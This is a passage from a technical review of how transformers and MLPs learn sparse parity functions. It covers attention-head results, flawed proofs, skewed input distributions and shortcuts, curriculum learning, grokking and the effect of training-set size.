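*Attention Learning is Needed to Efficiently Learn Parity Function* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2025), the first version of the same work, made the broader claim that a transformer with k trainable heads can learn any k-parity on uniform inputs, with a number of parameters proportional to k and independent of d.

That version used a different model, which spaced the d positions evenly around a circle so that two coordinates described each one. Each head learned a direction to attend to, and the model averaged the heads' outputs instead of multiplying them. If each head selected a different relevant bit, a frozen feed-forward layer with k units could compute the parity from the average, as in the one-head solution.

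Even as stated, the theorem doesn't show that learning is fast. It guarantees that each step multiplies the loss by at most a constant c below 1, but the proof only establishes this for c of about 1 − 2^(−d). So for d = 50, it guarantees a low loss only after more than 10¹⁵ steps. The proof also assumes exact gradients over all 2^d inputs and a softmax so sharp that each head selects almost a single position. Han and Ghoshdastidar acknowledged that the theorem therefore doesn't cover the smoother attention common in practice.

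The proof in the first version also contains a sign error. Raising the score of one position lowers the attention weights of all the others, so these effects should enter the derivative of softmax with a minus sign. The proof adds them instead, and its lower bound on the size of the gradient depends on this error, so the general theorem is unproven. The current version corrects the sign but covers only k = 2, and Han and Ghoshdastidar now say that their method of making the heads specialize does not extend easily to larger k.

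The first version's title refers to a separate theorem about a transformer in which only the feed-forward layer is trained and the attention is frozen. With h frozen heads, some position receives little attention from any of them on most inputs. If that position is relevant, flipping its bit reverses the label but barely changes the network's output. For at least one choice of S, the loss on long inputs is therefore at least about (1 − 5h²w/d)², where w measures the size of the feed-forward weights and a loss of 1 corresponds to guessing. With d = 1,000, h = 4 and w = 1, the loss is at least about 0.85. But the bound falls to zero when w reaches 12.5, so the theorem doesn't rule out a network that compensates for poor attention with larger weights. If each head can read only one position, larger weights don't help, and the number of frozen heads has to grow in proportion to d.

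### Experiments with three relevant bits

The current version replaces the general claim with a small experiment on k = 3. Han and Ghoshdastidar compared a model that multiplies the outputs of three heads with one that has six heads and a trainable two-layer feed-forward network. They trained both for 100 passes with d = 40 and 100 and m = 30, 60 and 90, repeating each configuration 50 times.

The model with built-in multiplication converged quickly at both input lengths, even without specially arranged starting queries. The model with a trainable feed-forward network converged in some runs at d = 40, but at d = 100 it had trouble finding the relevant bits and converged only with m = 90. It had twice as many heads, so a shortage of heads was not the problem. The difficulty probably arose because an untrained feed-forward network gives the attention scores a much weaker signal than built-in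 multiplication does. Attention receives little signal for finding the bits until the network has partly learned the computation, which qualifies the evidence from other tasks that computing with the right bits is the easy part of learning. The computation may still be easy once attention has found the bits.

### How many heads are needed

A single attention head can count how many of the relevant bits are 1, which is enough to compute parity when a suitable feed-forward layer follows. An arbitrary function of k bits may also depend on which bits are 1, so Edelman and colleagues' general construction with ordinary positional embeddings uses one head per relevant bit, followed by a feed-forward network that stores the answer for each of the 2^k combinations. For k = 3, that network's two hidden layers have 96 and 16 units, compared with 16 and 8 when the answer depends only on the count.

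*When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?* (Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues, 2025) proves a stricter requirement for a different task. Each position in a sequence of N tokens has a list of q other positions, and the output at that position is some function of the tokens at the listed positions. A one-layer transformer can learn this task if it has at least q heads, but with fewer heads it fails even with unlimited data. With enough heads, the number of examples it needs is almost independent of N. Feed-forward networks need a number of examples at least proportional to N, even when all positions share the same list.

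This lower bound on heads doesn't contradict the one-head solution for k-parity, because it concerns a task with different inputs and outputs. In the retrieval task, each input lists the relevant positions, which vary between inputs, and the transformer has to learn to follow the list. In a sparse parity, the positions are fixed but not given, so the difficulty is finding them. Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues also assume a learner that finds the best-fitting parameters regardless of computing time, which removes the obstacle that makes parity hard.

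Extra heads may still help training. Nothing in the parity task determines which head should take which bit, so the assignment depends on the starting weights. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) describes the same symmetry in a related task, where a solution assigns one head to each group of relevant positions and the heads can be reordered freely. Han and Ghoshdastidar broke the symmetry deliberately, with opposite queries. With random starting weights, specialization may take longer. Sagitova and colleagues found that in their single-location model, no head specialized at first, and then different heads aligned one after another with different parts of the signal. They also note that many heads remain redundant in practice.

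### Attention maps after training on parity

The first version of Han and Ghoshdastidar's paper includes attention maps for k = 3 and d = 20, from a model with trained attention and a frozen feed-forward layer. When the relevant bits were 8, 11 and 18, each of the three heads put nearly all its attention on a different one of them. When two relevant bits were neighbours, such as 16 and 17, two heads often learned the same direction, halfway between those bits, and each split its attention almost equally between the two.

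The model can still compute the parity in the second case, because two heads that each output half of bit 16 plus half of bit 17 contribute the same total as two heads that read one bit each. But someone who took only the top position from each head might list one of the two bits twice and miss the other. Summing the attention weights across heads would avoid this, since positions 16 and 17 would each have a total of about 1. Han and Ghoshdastidar observed that relevant bits typically received high attention, but left open how to recover S from a trained network.

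The overlap arises partly because the circular arrangement gives neighbouring positions similar vectors. The current version uses random position vectors, which do not have this similarity between neighbours.

Evidence from transformers that also train their feed-forward layer is more limited. Both Baherwani and colleagues and Wen, Lin and colleagues observed attention shifting during training in ways that fit the idea that it learns to select the relevant bits. Han and Ghoshdastidar proved a match between heads and bits for their two-head model, but no theorem yet guarantees one for ordinary transformers.

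## How the distribution of training inputs changes the task

On uniform inputs, the parity of any wrong guess at S matches the label half the time. This can fail on other input distributions. If the relevant bits tend to agree with each other, or if every bit is usually +1, single bits and pairs of bits carry information about S, and gradient descent can find S much faster. On such inputs, a network can also reach high accuracy without computing the parity.

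### A mixture that reveals the support

Yin and colleagues describe a family of input distributions with one parameter, ρ, between 0 and 1. With probability ρ, an input is uniform, meaning that all d bits are fair coin flips. Otherwise it is skewed, meaning that the k relevant bits all take the same random value, +1 or −1, and only the irrelevant bits are fair coin flips. The labels are correct in both cases.

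On a skewed input, the product of an even number of relevant bits is +1, while the product of an odd number equals the shared sign, which averages to zero. On uniform inputs, all such products average to zero. This gives the following averages over the whole mixture:

| Average of | k = 3 | k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 1 − ρ |
| Label × one relevant bit | 1 − ρ | 0 |
| Label × one irrelevant bit | 0 | 0 |
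| Label × two relevant bits | 0 | 1 − ρ |
| Two relevant bits, without the label | 1 − ρ | 1 − ρ |
| One relevant and one irrelevant bit, without the label | 0 | 0 |

For odd k, each relevant bit correlates with the label on its own, so a learner can test the bits one at a time. For even k, single bits are still uninformative, but pairs of bits provide information about the label.

The last two rows show that S can be found without any labels. For d = 50 and ρ = 1/2, a relevant pair has an average product of 0.5 and every other pair has an average of 0. By Hoeffding's inequality, 375 unlabelled inputs are enough to classify all 1,225 pairs correctly with 99% probability. Generating these inputs requires already knowing S.

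### Fixed features fail where a trained network succeeds

*Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (Daniely and Malach, 2020) uses this mixture with ρ = 1/2 and odd k to prove that gradient descent on a two-layer network can learn parities that linear methods cannot. Here, a linear method fixes N features in advance and trains only the weights that combine them.

For k up to d/16, any linear method on N fixed features provably has a loss of at least 1/2 − √N·B/(2^k·√2) for at least one choice of relevant bits, where B is the largest permitted norm of the weights. The loss is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y·f(x)), which is 1 for a model that always outputs zero. Copying one relevant bit already achieves a loss of 1/2, because it is right on every skewed input and no better than guessing on the uniform ones. Fixed features can therefore barely improve on copying unless N or B is exponentially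 large in k. For k = 20, a linear method with a million features would need a weight norm above about 740 before the bound dropped to zero.

The network overcomes this limit by changing its first layer. As in Barak and colleagues' proof, after one step this layer consists only of the scaled gradient. In enough neurons, the gradient is large for the relevant bits, which have a correlation of 1/2 with the label, and close to zero for the irrelevant bits. Those neurons then respond almost entirely to the sum of the relevant bits, and further training combines them to compute the parity.

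The guarantee proves that learning is possible but gives little information about practical sizes. The error bound is small only if the number of neurons is well above k^16 and the number of input bits, d, is well above k^34. For k = 3, ignoring constants, d must exceed 10^16. The result does cover uniform inputs, because they make up half of the mixture. The error on them is at most twice the overall error, so a network with a small overall error has learned the parity.

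*The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (2025) shows that if gradient descent could learn a class of functions under every input distribution, then linear combinations of random features could, in the average case, learn most of that class. Parities are hard for random features, so a network that learns them must rely on something specific about the distribution of its training inputs.

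### A one-layer transformer on the same mixture

Yin and colleagues make a stronger claim for a one-layer transformer in their Theorem 4.1. It assumes that k is proportional to d, ρ is a constant below 1, all attention scores start at zero, and the training set has at least on the order of d^(2+ε) examples for some small ε > 0. According to the theorem, one gradient step is then enough to predict the label of every possible input with an error of about d^(−1+ε).

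The model is the one-head solution described earlier. Training changes only the attention scores. The function cos(kπz/2), which turns the head's average z into the answer, stays fixed.

The proof starts from equal attention weights of 1/d and approximates the cosine near zero by a parabola, 1 − cz². The gradient for position j then contains the average of y·xᵢ·xⱼ for every other position i. If i and j are both relevant, xᵢ and xⱼ cancel with their copies in y, leaving the product of the other k − 2 relevant bits, which averages 1 − ρ when k is even. If either is irrelevant, the average is zero. Each relevant position has k − 1 relevant partners whose contributions add up, so its gradient differs from that of an irrelevant position. Yin and colleagues conclude that the gradient step moves nearly all the attention to the relevant positions, giving each about 1/k.

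The fixed output function already contains k and the rule for turning a count into a parity. A function built for the wrong k would fail even with perfect attention. For example, if a head attends equally to eight relevant bits and two of them are −1, z is 0.5. The function for k = 4 then gives cos(π) = −1, although the product is +1. The result also applies only when k is a multiple of 4, because the function is a plain cosine. Even a correct proof would show only that training can select the relevant positions when the model is already built to compute parity from them.

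The proof also has two errors. The parabola is a good approximation only when kz is small, and kz is not small when k is proportional to d. With d = 128 and k = 64, the sizes Yin and colleagues used in their experiments on intermediate steps, z is about ±0.5 on skewed inputs, so the cosine has gone through about eight full periods. Averaging over the random irrelevant bits then multiplies the signal by cos(kπ/2d)^(d−k), or about 2^(−32), which nearly cancels it. For ρ = 1/2, the exact gradients on relevant and irrelevant positions differ by only about 10^(−10), while the sampling error with d² = 16,384 examples is about 0.006.

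For d = 50, k = 4 and ρ = 1/2, the approximation is more reasonable, but the gradient has the opposite effect to the one the theorem needs. The derivative of the loss is larger for relevant positions, so gradient descent lowers their scores relative to the others. This happens because the label of a skewed input is +1 when k is even, and the model already outputs nearly +1 when z is close to zero. Relevant bits that all agree push z away from zero, so attending to them less reduces the loss. The theorem is therefore unproven, and training on the mixture may even turn this model's attention away from S.

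Yin and colleagues also found that the same skew harms training with written-out intermediate steps.

### High accuracy without the parity

Suppose that k = 4 and ρ = 0.1, so that 10% of inputs are uniform and 90% are skewed. On the skewed inputs, the four relevant bits are equal, so their product is always +1. A network that always answers +1 is right on all of these inputs and on half of the uniform ones, for a total accuracy of 95%. For k = 3, the product of three equal bits is the shared bit itself, so copying one relevant bit is also 95% accurate. Both shortcuts are right on only 50% of uniform inputs. A network can therefore reach 95% accuracy using none of the relevant bits when k = 4, and only one of the three when k = 3.

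For any ρ, these shortcuts have an accuracy of 1 − ρ/2. A network with error e on the mixture has an error of at most e/ρ on uniform inputs, because its mistakes could all fall there. The flip test is guaranteed to identify S when the error on uniform inputs is below 1/4, so e has to be below ρ/4:

| ρ | Accuracy of the shortcut | Accuracy needed to guarantee that the flip test finds S |
|---|---|---|
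| 1 | 50% | above 75% |
| 0.5 | 75% | above 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 95% | above 97.5% |
| 0.01 | 99.5% | above 99.75% |
| 0 | 100% | no accuracy is enough |

A network can also depend on exactly the right bits but compute the wrong function. For k = 3, the majority vote of the relevant bits is right on every skewed input but on only a quarter of uniform ones, because it matches the product only when all three bits are equal. Its accuracy at ρ = 0.1 is 92.5%. In a flip test on uniform inputs, flipping a relevant bit changes the answer half the time and flipping an irrelevant bit never does, so the test identifies S even though the network hasn't learned the parity.

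These answers are wrong only on uniform inputs. At ρ = 0.1 and k = 4, 5% of all examples have the label −1, so the constant answer gets them wrong. A network that keeps reducing its training loss eventually has to fit these examples, either by computing the parity or, if the training set is fixed, by memorizing them. But the shortcut may slow down learning S. Once a network answers +1 with a large enough margin, the hinge loss and its gradient are zero on skewed inputs. If the network hasn't found the relevant bits by then, it has to find them from the uniform inputs, which are only a tenth of each batch.

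At ρ = 0, the data don't distinguish the parity from the shortcuts, so what the network learns depends on which functions training favours. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied networks that never see certain combinations of bits. They found that training tends to produce the lowest-degree function that fits the data, where the degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together in any term. They proved this for random-feature models and two kinds of linear network, and saw the same tendency in experiments with transformers in which every position can attend to every other. This tendency can fade when each position can attend only to earlier ones.

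For even k, the lowest-degree function that fits skewed inputs is the constant +1. For k = 3, the lowest degree that fits is 1, and the tie-breaking rule selects the average of the three relevant bits over a copy of one bit because the average has a smaller sum of squared coefficients. The sign of that average is the majority vote of the three bits, so for ρ = 0 the network is predicted to use all three relevant bits but be wrong on 75% of uniform inputs.

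Less extreme gaps in the data can have a similar effect. *Making Transformers Logical* (2026) uses the parity of two bits as a test case and leaves out inputs on which both are −1. On the remaining inputs, x₁x₂ equals x₁ + x₂ − 1. On the missing combination, the sum gives −3, but the correct label is +1.

### Biased bits and a change of distribution

A designer can make parity easier without knowing S by biasing every bit in the same way. Cornacchia and Mossel (2023), in *A Mathematical Model for Curriculum Learning for Parities*, set each bit to +1 independently with probability p, which gives it an average of μ = 2p − 1. The covariance between the label and a relevant bit is then μ^(k−1) − μ^(k+1), while for an irrelevant bit it is zero. For k = 10:

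| p | μ | Covariance of a relevant bit with the label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.0000005 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.0015 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.048 |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.074 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.004 |

The training signal is weak when p, the probability that an input bit is +1, is near 0.5 or extremely close to 0 or 1. Near 0.5 the inputs are almost uniform, and at p = 0.999 about 90% of 100-bit inputs consist entirely of +1s. In Cornacchia and Mossel's experiments with k = 10 and d = 100, training took more than 100,000 steps for p near 0.5 and at p = 0.001 and 0.999, but was much faster for other values close to 0 or 1.

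Training on biased inputs alone did not teach the networks the parity on uniform inputs, so they were trained in two stages, first on biased inputs and then on uniform ones. This is a form of curriculum learning, in which a model sees easier examples first. In one experiment, a two-layer MLP with 100 hidden units learned a parity with k = 20 and d = 100, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ candidate sets. With p = 39/40, the error on uniform inputs stayed at 50% throughout the first stage, then fell quickly to zero after the switch. Training took 16,000 epochs in total. Without the biased stage, the network was still at chance after 25,000 epochs.

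The error stayed at 50% because biased inputs rarely resemble uniform ones. At p = 39/40, about 99.9% of inputs have at most three of the 20 relevant bits equal to −1, compared with only 0.13% of uniform inputs. The network can learn from biased inputs which bits matter, but not how the label continues to alternate as more of those bits become −1. When Cornacchia and Mossel instead moved p gradually towards 1/2, the error on uniform inputs declined slowly, without a long plateau.

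They also proved that two stages are enough for a two-layer network when k is even. The first layer finds the relevant bits from one large biased batch, and the second layer learns the parity from uniform inputs. With a specially chosen loss, total computation is on the order of d³k⁸, up to logarithmic factors, even if k grows with d. This improves on checking every candidate set of k bits when k is large. For d = 50 and k = 4, however, d³k⁸ is about 8 billion, while there are only 230,300 candidate sets.

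The strategy relies on the same parity applying to all inputs. Cornacchia and Mossel constructed functions that compute the parity of one set when few bits are +1 and of a different set otherwise. If the biased stage covers only one of these cases, it provides no information about the other set. They proved that for any curriculum with a fixed number of stages, gradient descent with noisy gradients on fully connected networks of polynomial size fails to learn some function of this kind.

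#### Sorting a single dataset

Cornacchia and Mossel assumed that labelled examples were available for any p. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi (2023), in *Provable Advantage of Curriculum Learning on Parity Targets with Mixed Inputs*, used a single dataset in which most inputs are uniform and a small share are sparse, meaning that most of their bits are +1. They call this share ρ, the reverse of Yin and colleagues' usage. Their curriculum trains on the sparse inputs first and then on the whole dataset, and sorting the inputs requires only counting the −1s in each.

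In ordinary training, most inputs in each batch are uniform, and they obscure the signal from the sparse ones. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi proved that with the curriculum, a two-layer network learns any parity of fixed size in about d steps, up to logarithmic factors. They also proved that without it, any fully connected network with about d parameters needs on the order of d^(1+δ) steps if k is at least 6 and the sparse share is around d^(−3−δ) for some δ > 0. The second result assumes noisy gradients, so it doesn't strictly apply to ordinary stochastic gradient descent.

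Their experiments with a five-layer MLP, k = 5 and d = 100 showed the same difference. Without the curriculum, training took more steps as the share of sparse inputs fell, but with the curriculum the share made no difference to the number of steps. When half the inputs were sparse, the curriculum slowed training.

Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi also tested a six-layer transformer with k = 7 and d = 100. Each bit of a sparse input was +1 with probability 0.99, and 1% of the inputs were sparse. Training on the sparse inputs first reduced the number of examples and steps the transformer needed, but by less than it did for the other networks. This is direct evidence that the order of inputs matters for an ordinary transformer with a trainable feed-forward layer. Abbe, Cornacchia and Lotfi measured accuracy and speed but did not check whether attention had settled on the relevant bits after the sparse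 stage. Accuracy on the sparse inputs would be weak evidence of this, because always answering +1 would be about 93% accurate on them.

The sparse inputs also have to be in the dataset. The cut-off in this experiment was 25 or fewer −1s out of 100, and only about one in 3.5 million uniformly random inputs meets it. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* suggests computing favourable examples from unfavourable ones instead, as recent attacks on learning with errors, a related cryptographic problem, have done, but it leaves open when this can be done efficiently.

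#### Small random biases and later work

A strong bias towards +1 isn't always necessary. In *Low-dimensional functions are efficiently learnable under randomly biased distributions*, Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2025) gave each bit its own random average between −η and η. They proved that if k and η are fixed, a two-layer network can learn any function of k bits from about d² examples for most choices of these averages. For a parity, the covariance between the label and a relevant bit has the product of the other k − 1 averages as a factor, so it shrinks quickly as η falls or k grows. If η is small enough, the number of examples needed returns to the order of d^(k−1), as for uniform inputs.

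The experiments used a sum of three products, of one, three and six bits, with d = 50 and higher. On uniform inputs, the network learned the single bit quickly and then stalled. As η increased to 0.5, this plateau gradually disappeared.

In *Positive Distribution Shift as a Framework for Understanding Tractable Learning*, Medvedev, Attias and colleagues (2026) generalize the idea of training on one distribution in order to do well on another. Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) connect this idea to transformers in *Learning through Internalization*. They proved that a simplified one-layer transformer, with linear attention and a fixed feed-forward layer, can learn a sparse parity by first writing out intermediate steps and then training on examples with fewer and fewer of them. The written steps change during training and give the model extra information about S, but the input bits need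 not change.

*Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025) likewise keeps the inputs uniform and uses the parities of the first one, two or more relevant bits as subtasks. Paren instead varies the number of training examples and finds this type of curriculum most effective for transformers.

### What to report about the training inputs

Success on a non-uniform distribution can count as evidence about S only if researchers report how they generated the inputs and whether they used S to do so. If they used S, a useful baseline is how well a simple method recovers it from the inputs alone. In the mixture with ρ = 1/2, counting how often pairs of bits agree is enough to recover S, so a network that finds S there has not overcome the difficulty of the uniform task.

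Papers also need to give the accuracy of the best constant answer and of the best single bit, since 95% can mean almost complete success on one distribution and no progress on another. They should report accuracy on uniform inputs separately. If only the overall error is available, dividing it by the share of uniform inputs gives an upper limit on the error on uniform inputs. This doubles the error for Daniely and Malach's mixture but barely changes it for a dataset with 1% sparse inputs. Error on a test set of strongly biased inputs can't be usefully converted, as the 50% error during Cornacchia and Mossel's first stage shows.

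The flip test should also use uniform inputs. Flipping one relevant bit of an input from a skewed distribution produces a combination that the network may rarely or never have seen in training, so its response may not reflect how it behaves on other inputs.

Finally, researchers should state whether they fixed the output function in advance for the correct k, which leaves training only the positions to find.

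## Learning from a limited set of examples

For d = 50 and k = 3, about 20 uniform examples are enough to determine S. Networks need far more. A network trained on a fixed set of N examples may learn their labels without learning the parity, a risk that online training avoids.

### Fitting the labels without the parity

With d = 40 input bits, there are about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. A training set of 1,000 examples gives the labels for only those inputs, so a function that fits it perfectly can give any answer on the rest. The parity of the bits in S is only one of these functions.

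Training accuracy also can't support the flip test, which is guaranteed to work only if the network is right on both an input and its single-bit flips. With 1,000 examples of 40 bits, the flipped copies of a training example are almost never in the training set, so a network can get every training example right and still respond arbitrarily to flips. The guarantee does hold if the network is accurate on new random inputs. A network with 100% training accuracy and 50% test accuracy has fitted its examples but shows no sign of having learned the parity. If both accuracies are 50%, it hasn't even fitted the examples.

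For small d, a random test set contains many inputs that are also in the training set. If both sets are independent uniform samples, a lookup table that stores the training labels and guesses on all other inputs has an expected test accuracy of 1 − ½·exp(−N/2^d). With N = 2,400 training examples, this accuracy is 95% for d = 10, 72% for d = 12 and 50.5% for d = 18. A high test score on 10-bit inputs may therefore reflect only memorization.

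### Delayed generalization

Sometimes a network fits its training set, stays at chance on new inputs for a long time, and then abruptly starts getting those right too, which is called grokking. Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla (2023), in *A Tale of Two Circuits*, studied it in a two-layer ReLU network with 1,000 hidden units, trained on 1,000 examples with d = 40 and k = 3. Test accuracy jumped from chance to 100% well after training accuracy had reached 100%. The test set had only 100 inputs, but a perfect score on it makes an error rate above 3% unlikely, so the flip test would identify S.

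During the online plateau, the training loss also stays flat because the network has no fixed examples to memorize. On a fixed set, the training loss falls early, and only the test accuracy shows that the network has not yet identified S.

Merrill and colleagues removed hidden units from the network, starting with those that had the smallest incoming weights, and recorded how few units could reproduce the full network's predictions. This number fell by orders of magnitude just as test accuracy rose. For most of training, the remaining units did not stand out from the others. Shortly before test accuracy jumped, their weights began to grow rapidly, while the weights of most other units shrank. Merrill and colleagues attribute the change to weight decay, which is the main influence on the parameters once the hinge loss reaches zero on every training example.

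*Two Speeds of Learning* follows the same task in a feed-forward network with 1,200 training examples and in a one-block transformer with 1,000. It divides each network into a readout, the final linear layer, and a representation, the vector that the readout receives. It measures the representation by projecting the vectors onto random directions and counting how many directions are needed for a flat boundary to separate the two labels at least half the time. A lower number means the labels are easier to separate. For the readout, it measures whether gradient updates favour the training examples over new ones.

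The readout adapted to the training examples first. Its bias towards them typically peaked after training accuracy reached 100% and before test accuracy began to rise, then faded. The representation improved slowly from the beginning. This contradicts a strict reading of an earlier account by Kumar and colleagues, in which the representation hardly changes until grokking begins. Across sparse parity and two other tasks, 20% to 80% of the improvement measured on training inputs came before test accuracy began to rise. On new inputs the share was 5% to 50%, so in some settings nearly all of the improvement that matters for generalization came after that point.

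Only one of the three transformer runs on parity clearly grokked, so the evidence for transformers on this task is thin. The measure also shows only how well the representation separates the two labels, not whether it singles out the three relevant bits.

### More examples, slower training

A larger training set is harder to memorize, so it should favour learning the parity. Paren found that it can also keep a transformer from learning anything in the time available. The experiments compared three-layer MLPs with small GPT-style transformers (three blocks, 20 heads per layer) on uniform inputs with correct labels. Half of the d input bits were relevant, so these parities are not sparse in the strict sense. There are 48,620 possible sets of relevant bits for d = 18 and 705,432 for d = 22.

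Under a fixed budget, every run had at most 10,000 steps with batches of 256. Under a scaled budget, the number of steps was 1.25 times N, which gives about 320 passes over each example whatever the size of the set. The transformer's average accuracies for d = 18 were:

| Training examples N | Passes, fixed budget | Train, fixed | Test, fixed | Steps, scaled budget | Train, scaled | Test, scaled |
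|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 | 1,067 | 0.993 | 0.537 | 3,000 | 0.817 | 0.494 |
| 8,000 | 320 | 0.889 | 0.757 | 10,000 | 0.867 | 0.705 |
| 24,000 | 107 | 0.594 | 0.549 | 30,000 | 0.792 | 0.610 |
| 80,000 | 32 | 0.506 | 0.501 | 100,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 240,000 | – | – | – | 300,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New examples at every step | – | 0.500 | 0.500 | – | – | – |

With 2,400 examples and the fixed number of training steps, the transformer memorized the training set. With 80,000 examples and the same number of steps, its accuracy was at chance on both the training and test sets, so it had not fit even the training data. When it trained on the same 80,000 examples for ten times as many steps, it scored perfectly on both sets. A lookup table of the training examples would reach only 63% on the test set, so the transformer had learned the parity. The 80,000 examples were therefore sufficient,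 and the shorter run failed because it had too few steps.

The two rows for N = 8,000 describe the same setting, because 1.25 times 8,000 is 10,000. Their test accuracies differ by 0.05, which gives an idea of how much these averages vary by chance.

The partial scores also need careful interpretation because each is an average over at least five runs. In the scaled-budget experiments, Paren reports eight average test accuracies between 0.55 and 0.85, and all eight are within 0.01 of either 0.6 or 0.7. Five runs would average about 0.6 if one network learned the parity completely and the other four guessed, and about 0.7 if two learned it and three guessed. When the average is 0.70, the flip test might therefore recover S from two networks and nothing from the other three.

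MLPs didn't show the same slowdown. With 8,000 examples, both architectures reliably learned parities with d = 16. With ten times as many examples and the same 10,000 steps, the MLP reached d = 22, while the transformer's test accuracy at d = 16 fell from 1.000 to 0.736. Paren also constructed a case in which a transformer did worse with twice the width, 30 times as many examples, and twice as many steps. The larger transformer made about 21 passes over each example, compared with 320 for the smaller one.

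Paren argues that larger sets remain harder to optimize even when the number of passes is constant, but the evidence for this is weaker. For d = 22 and the scaled budget, training accuracy was 0.904 with 24,000 examples and 0.771 with 240,000, although the larger set had ten times as many steps. Test accuracy, however, rose from 0.597 to 0.702. Much of the high training accuracy on the smaller set must come from memorization, which is harder with 240,000 examples, so the comparison doesn't show that the transformer found the parity more slowly on the larger set. The fixed-budget test scores are better evidence of a slowdown because they compare accuracy on new inputs after the same number of steps.

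### Why repetition might help

Repetition has also helped on other tasks. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained transformers to compute greatest common divisors, modular products and matrix eigenvalues. For a fixed number of training steps, models that saw a small set of examples many times did better than models that saw a larger set once.

Liu, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Less Data, Faster Training*, trace the speed-up to sampling biases. In a finite sample, the parity of a wrong set of bits usually matches the label slightly more or less than half the time. Its correlation with the label is typically about 1/√N in size for N examples, or 0.011 for 8,000 examples and 0.0035 for 80,000. These accidental correlations persist when training reuses a fixed set of examples, but average out when every step uses new ones. They don't favour relevant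 bits over irrelevant ones, but Liu and colleagues argue that they help indirectly, by letting the network's layers grow in a way that speeds up later learning.

One of Paren's results fits this explanation better than an explanation based on the variety of inputs. For d = 12 there are only 4,096 possible inputs, so a random set of 80,000 examples almost certainly contains all of them, about 20 times each on average. Training on new examples also repeats every input, about 625 times on average over 10,000 steps. Yet the transformer's test accuracy was 0.975 with the fixed set and 0.499 with new examples. Both sources contain the same inputs, and the main difference is that the fixed set contains some of them more often than others. Paren did not test this explanation, and suggests measuring gradients or the Fourier gap to find the cause.

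The slowdown suggests a curriculum that needs no knowledge of S and no change to the input distribution. Paren took 80,000 examples and 10,000 steps, trained the transformer on a tenth of the examples for the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the steps, and then switched to the full set. The 90% version, which makes about 288 passes over the small set and only about three over the full set, worked best. Presumably the small set lets the transformer find the parity quickly, and the switch then penalizes whatever it has only memorized. Charton and Kempe similarly got faster learning and better final performance when they mixed the two stages, repeating a small random subset often while sampling normally from the rest.

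### What the architecture comparison can support

Paren's transformer had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLP. It was also trained with a lower learning rate, and only the transformer had weight decay, dropout (which randomly switches off parts of the network during training) and gradient clipping. The transformer received its input as a sequence of tokens, while the MLP received a single vector. Paren chose the sizes so that both networks would succeed on some problems and fail on others, and doesn't present the result as a contest. The slowdown with more data also appeared when the transformer had the MLP's learning rate, so the learning rate alone doesn't explain it, but the other differences might.

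It is less clear whether the results carry over to sparse parities, because k grows with d in the main experiments. In a side experiment with four relevant bits out of 14 to 20 and some wrong labels, Paren found that sparsity usually made little difference, except when data were scarce. The experiments measured only accuracy, so they show when a transformer learned the parity, but not whether its attention had found the relevant bits before the rest of the network could use them.

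### Data, width, time and luck

Edelman and colleagues had already studied training on fixed sets in 2023, with MLPs. They restated the statistical query bound as a trade-off between four resources. Let r be the number of parameters, T the number of training steps, τ the error in the gradients and δ the probability of success. If

r·T / (τ²·δ) ≤ ½ · (number of candidate sets),

then for at least one choice of S, training reveals nothing about S with probability at least 1 − δ. Since reducing the gradient error to τ takes about 1/τ² examples, the left-hand side is roughly parameters times steps times examples, divided by the chance of success. For d = 50 and k = 6, a learner that wants to succeed half the time needs the product of the first three to exceed about 4 million. It can meet that requirement with a large network, many steps or many examples, or it can accept a lower chance of success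 and restart more often. Like the original bound, this one assumes that the gradient errors may be as unhelpful as possible, and exceeding the limit doesn't guarantee success.

Edelman and colleagues also proved that such trades are possible with gradient descent. In one theorem, each hidden unit starts with s random weights equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. The network then needs a width of order (d/s)^k and a number of examples of order (s/k)^(k−1)·d²·log d. For k = 4, halving s makes the required width 16 times larger and the required number of examples 8 times smaller. This is the trade-off described earlier between a unit's Fourier gap and its chance of including the relevant bits. Edelman and colleagues compare the units that happen to include those bits to winning lottery tickets.

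They tested this in about 200,000 training runs, with widths from 10 to 100,000 and training sets of 100 to a million examples. Wider networks succeeded more often, with fewer examples and in fewer steps. Classical bounds based on a model's capacity suggest the opposite, since a wider network can also memorize more. Starting each unit with two non-zero weights worked best.

When the training set was barely large enough, networks still learned the parity, but only after many more steps, a pattern known as grokking. Somewhat larger sets could also make training slower and less reliable. This resembles Paren's result for transformers, so the effect is not unique to attention. The effect disappeared in wider MLPs, which may be why Paren didn't see it in MLPs with 320 hidden units per layer.

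### A guarantee for transformers that fit their data

These results do not establish how many training examples a transformer needs before fitting them well implies good answers on new inputs. Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026) address this question in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* for functions that are sums of ω parities, each on D bits. A single k-parity is the case ω = 1 and D = k.

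They use a PAC-Bayes bound, which limits the loss on new inputs by asking how well the network tolerates random changes to its weights. If the training loss stays low when the weights change slightly, the fit doesn't depend on finely tuned values and is less likely to be an accident of the sample. The steepness with which the loss rises around a solution is its sharpness. With noise of size σ on every weight, the bound has the form

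loss on new inputs ≤ σ²·(A + P) + 2·√[ (Σ²/2N) · (B/(2σ²) + ln(1/δ)) ]

A is an upper limit on the sharpness and is of order ωD³. B is an upper limit on the size of the weights and is of order D³ + ωD·(log d)². Σ measures how much the loss varies between inputs, δ is now the probability that the bound fails, and P corrects for the change in sharpness when the noise moves the weights.

Lintilhac and Shaikh obtain A and B from a transformer they built by hand. It computes each parity as in the one-head solution, and a second attention layer adds up the results.

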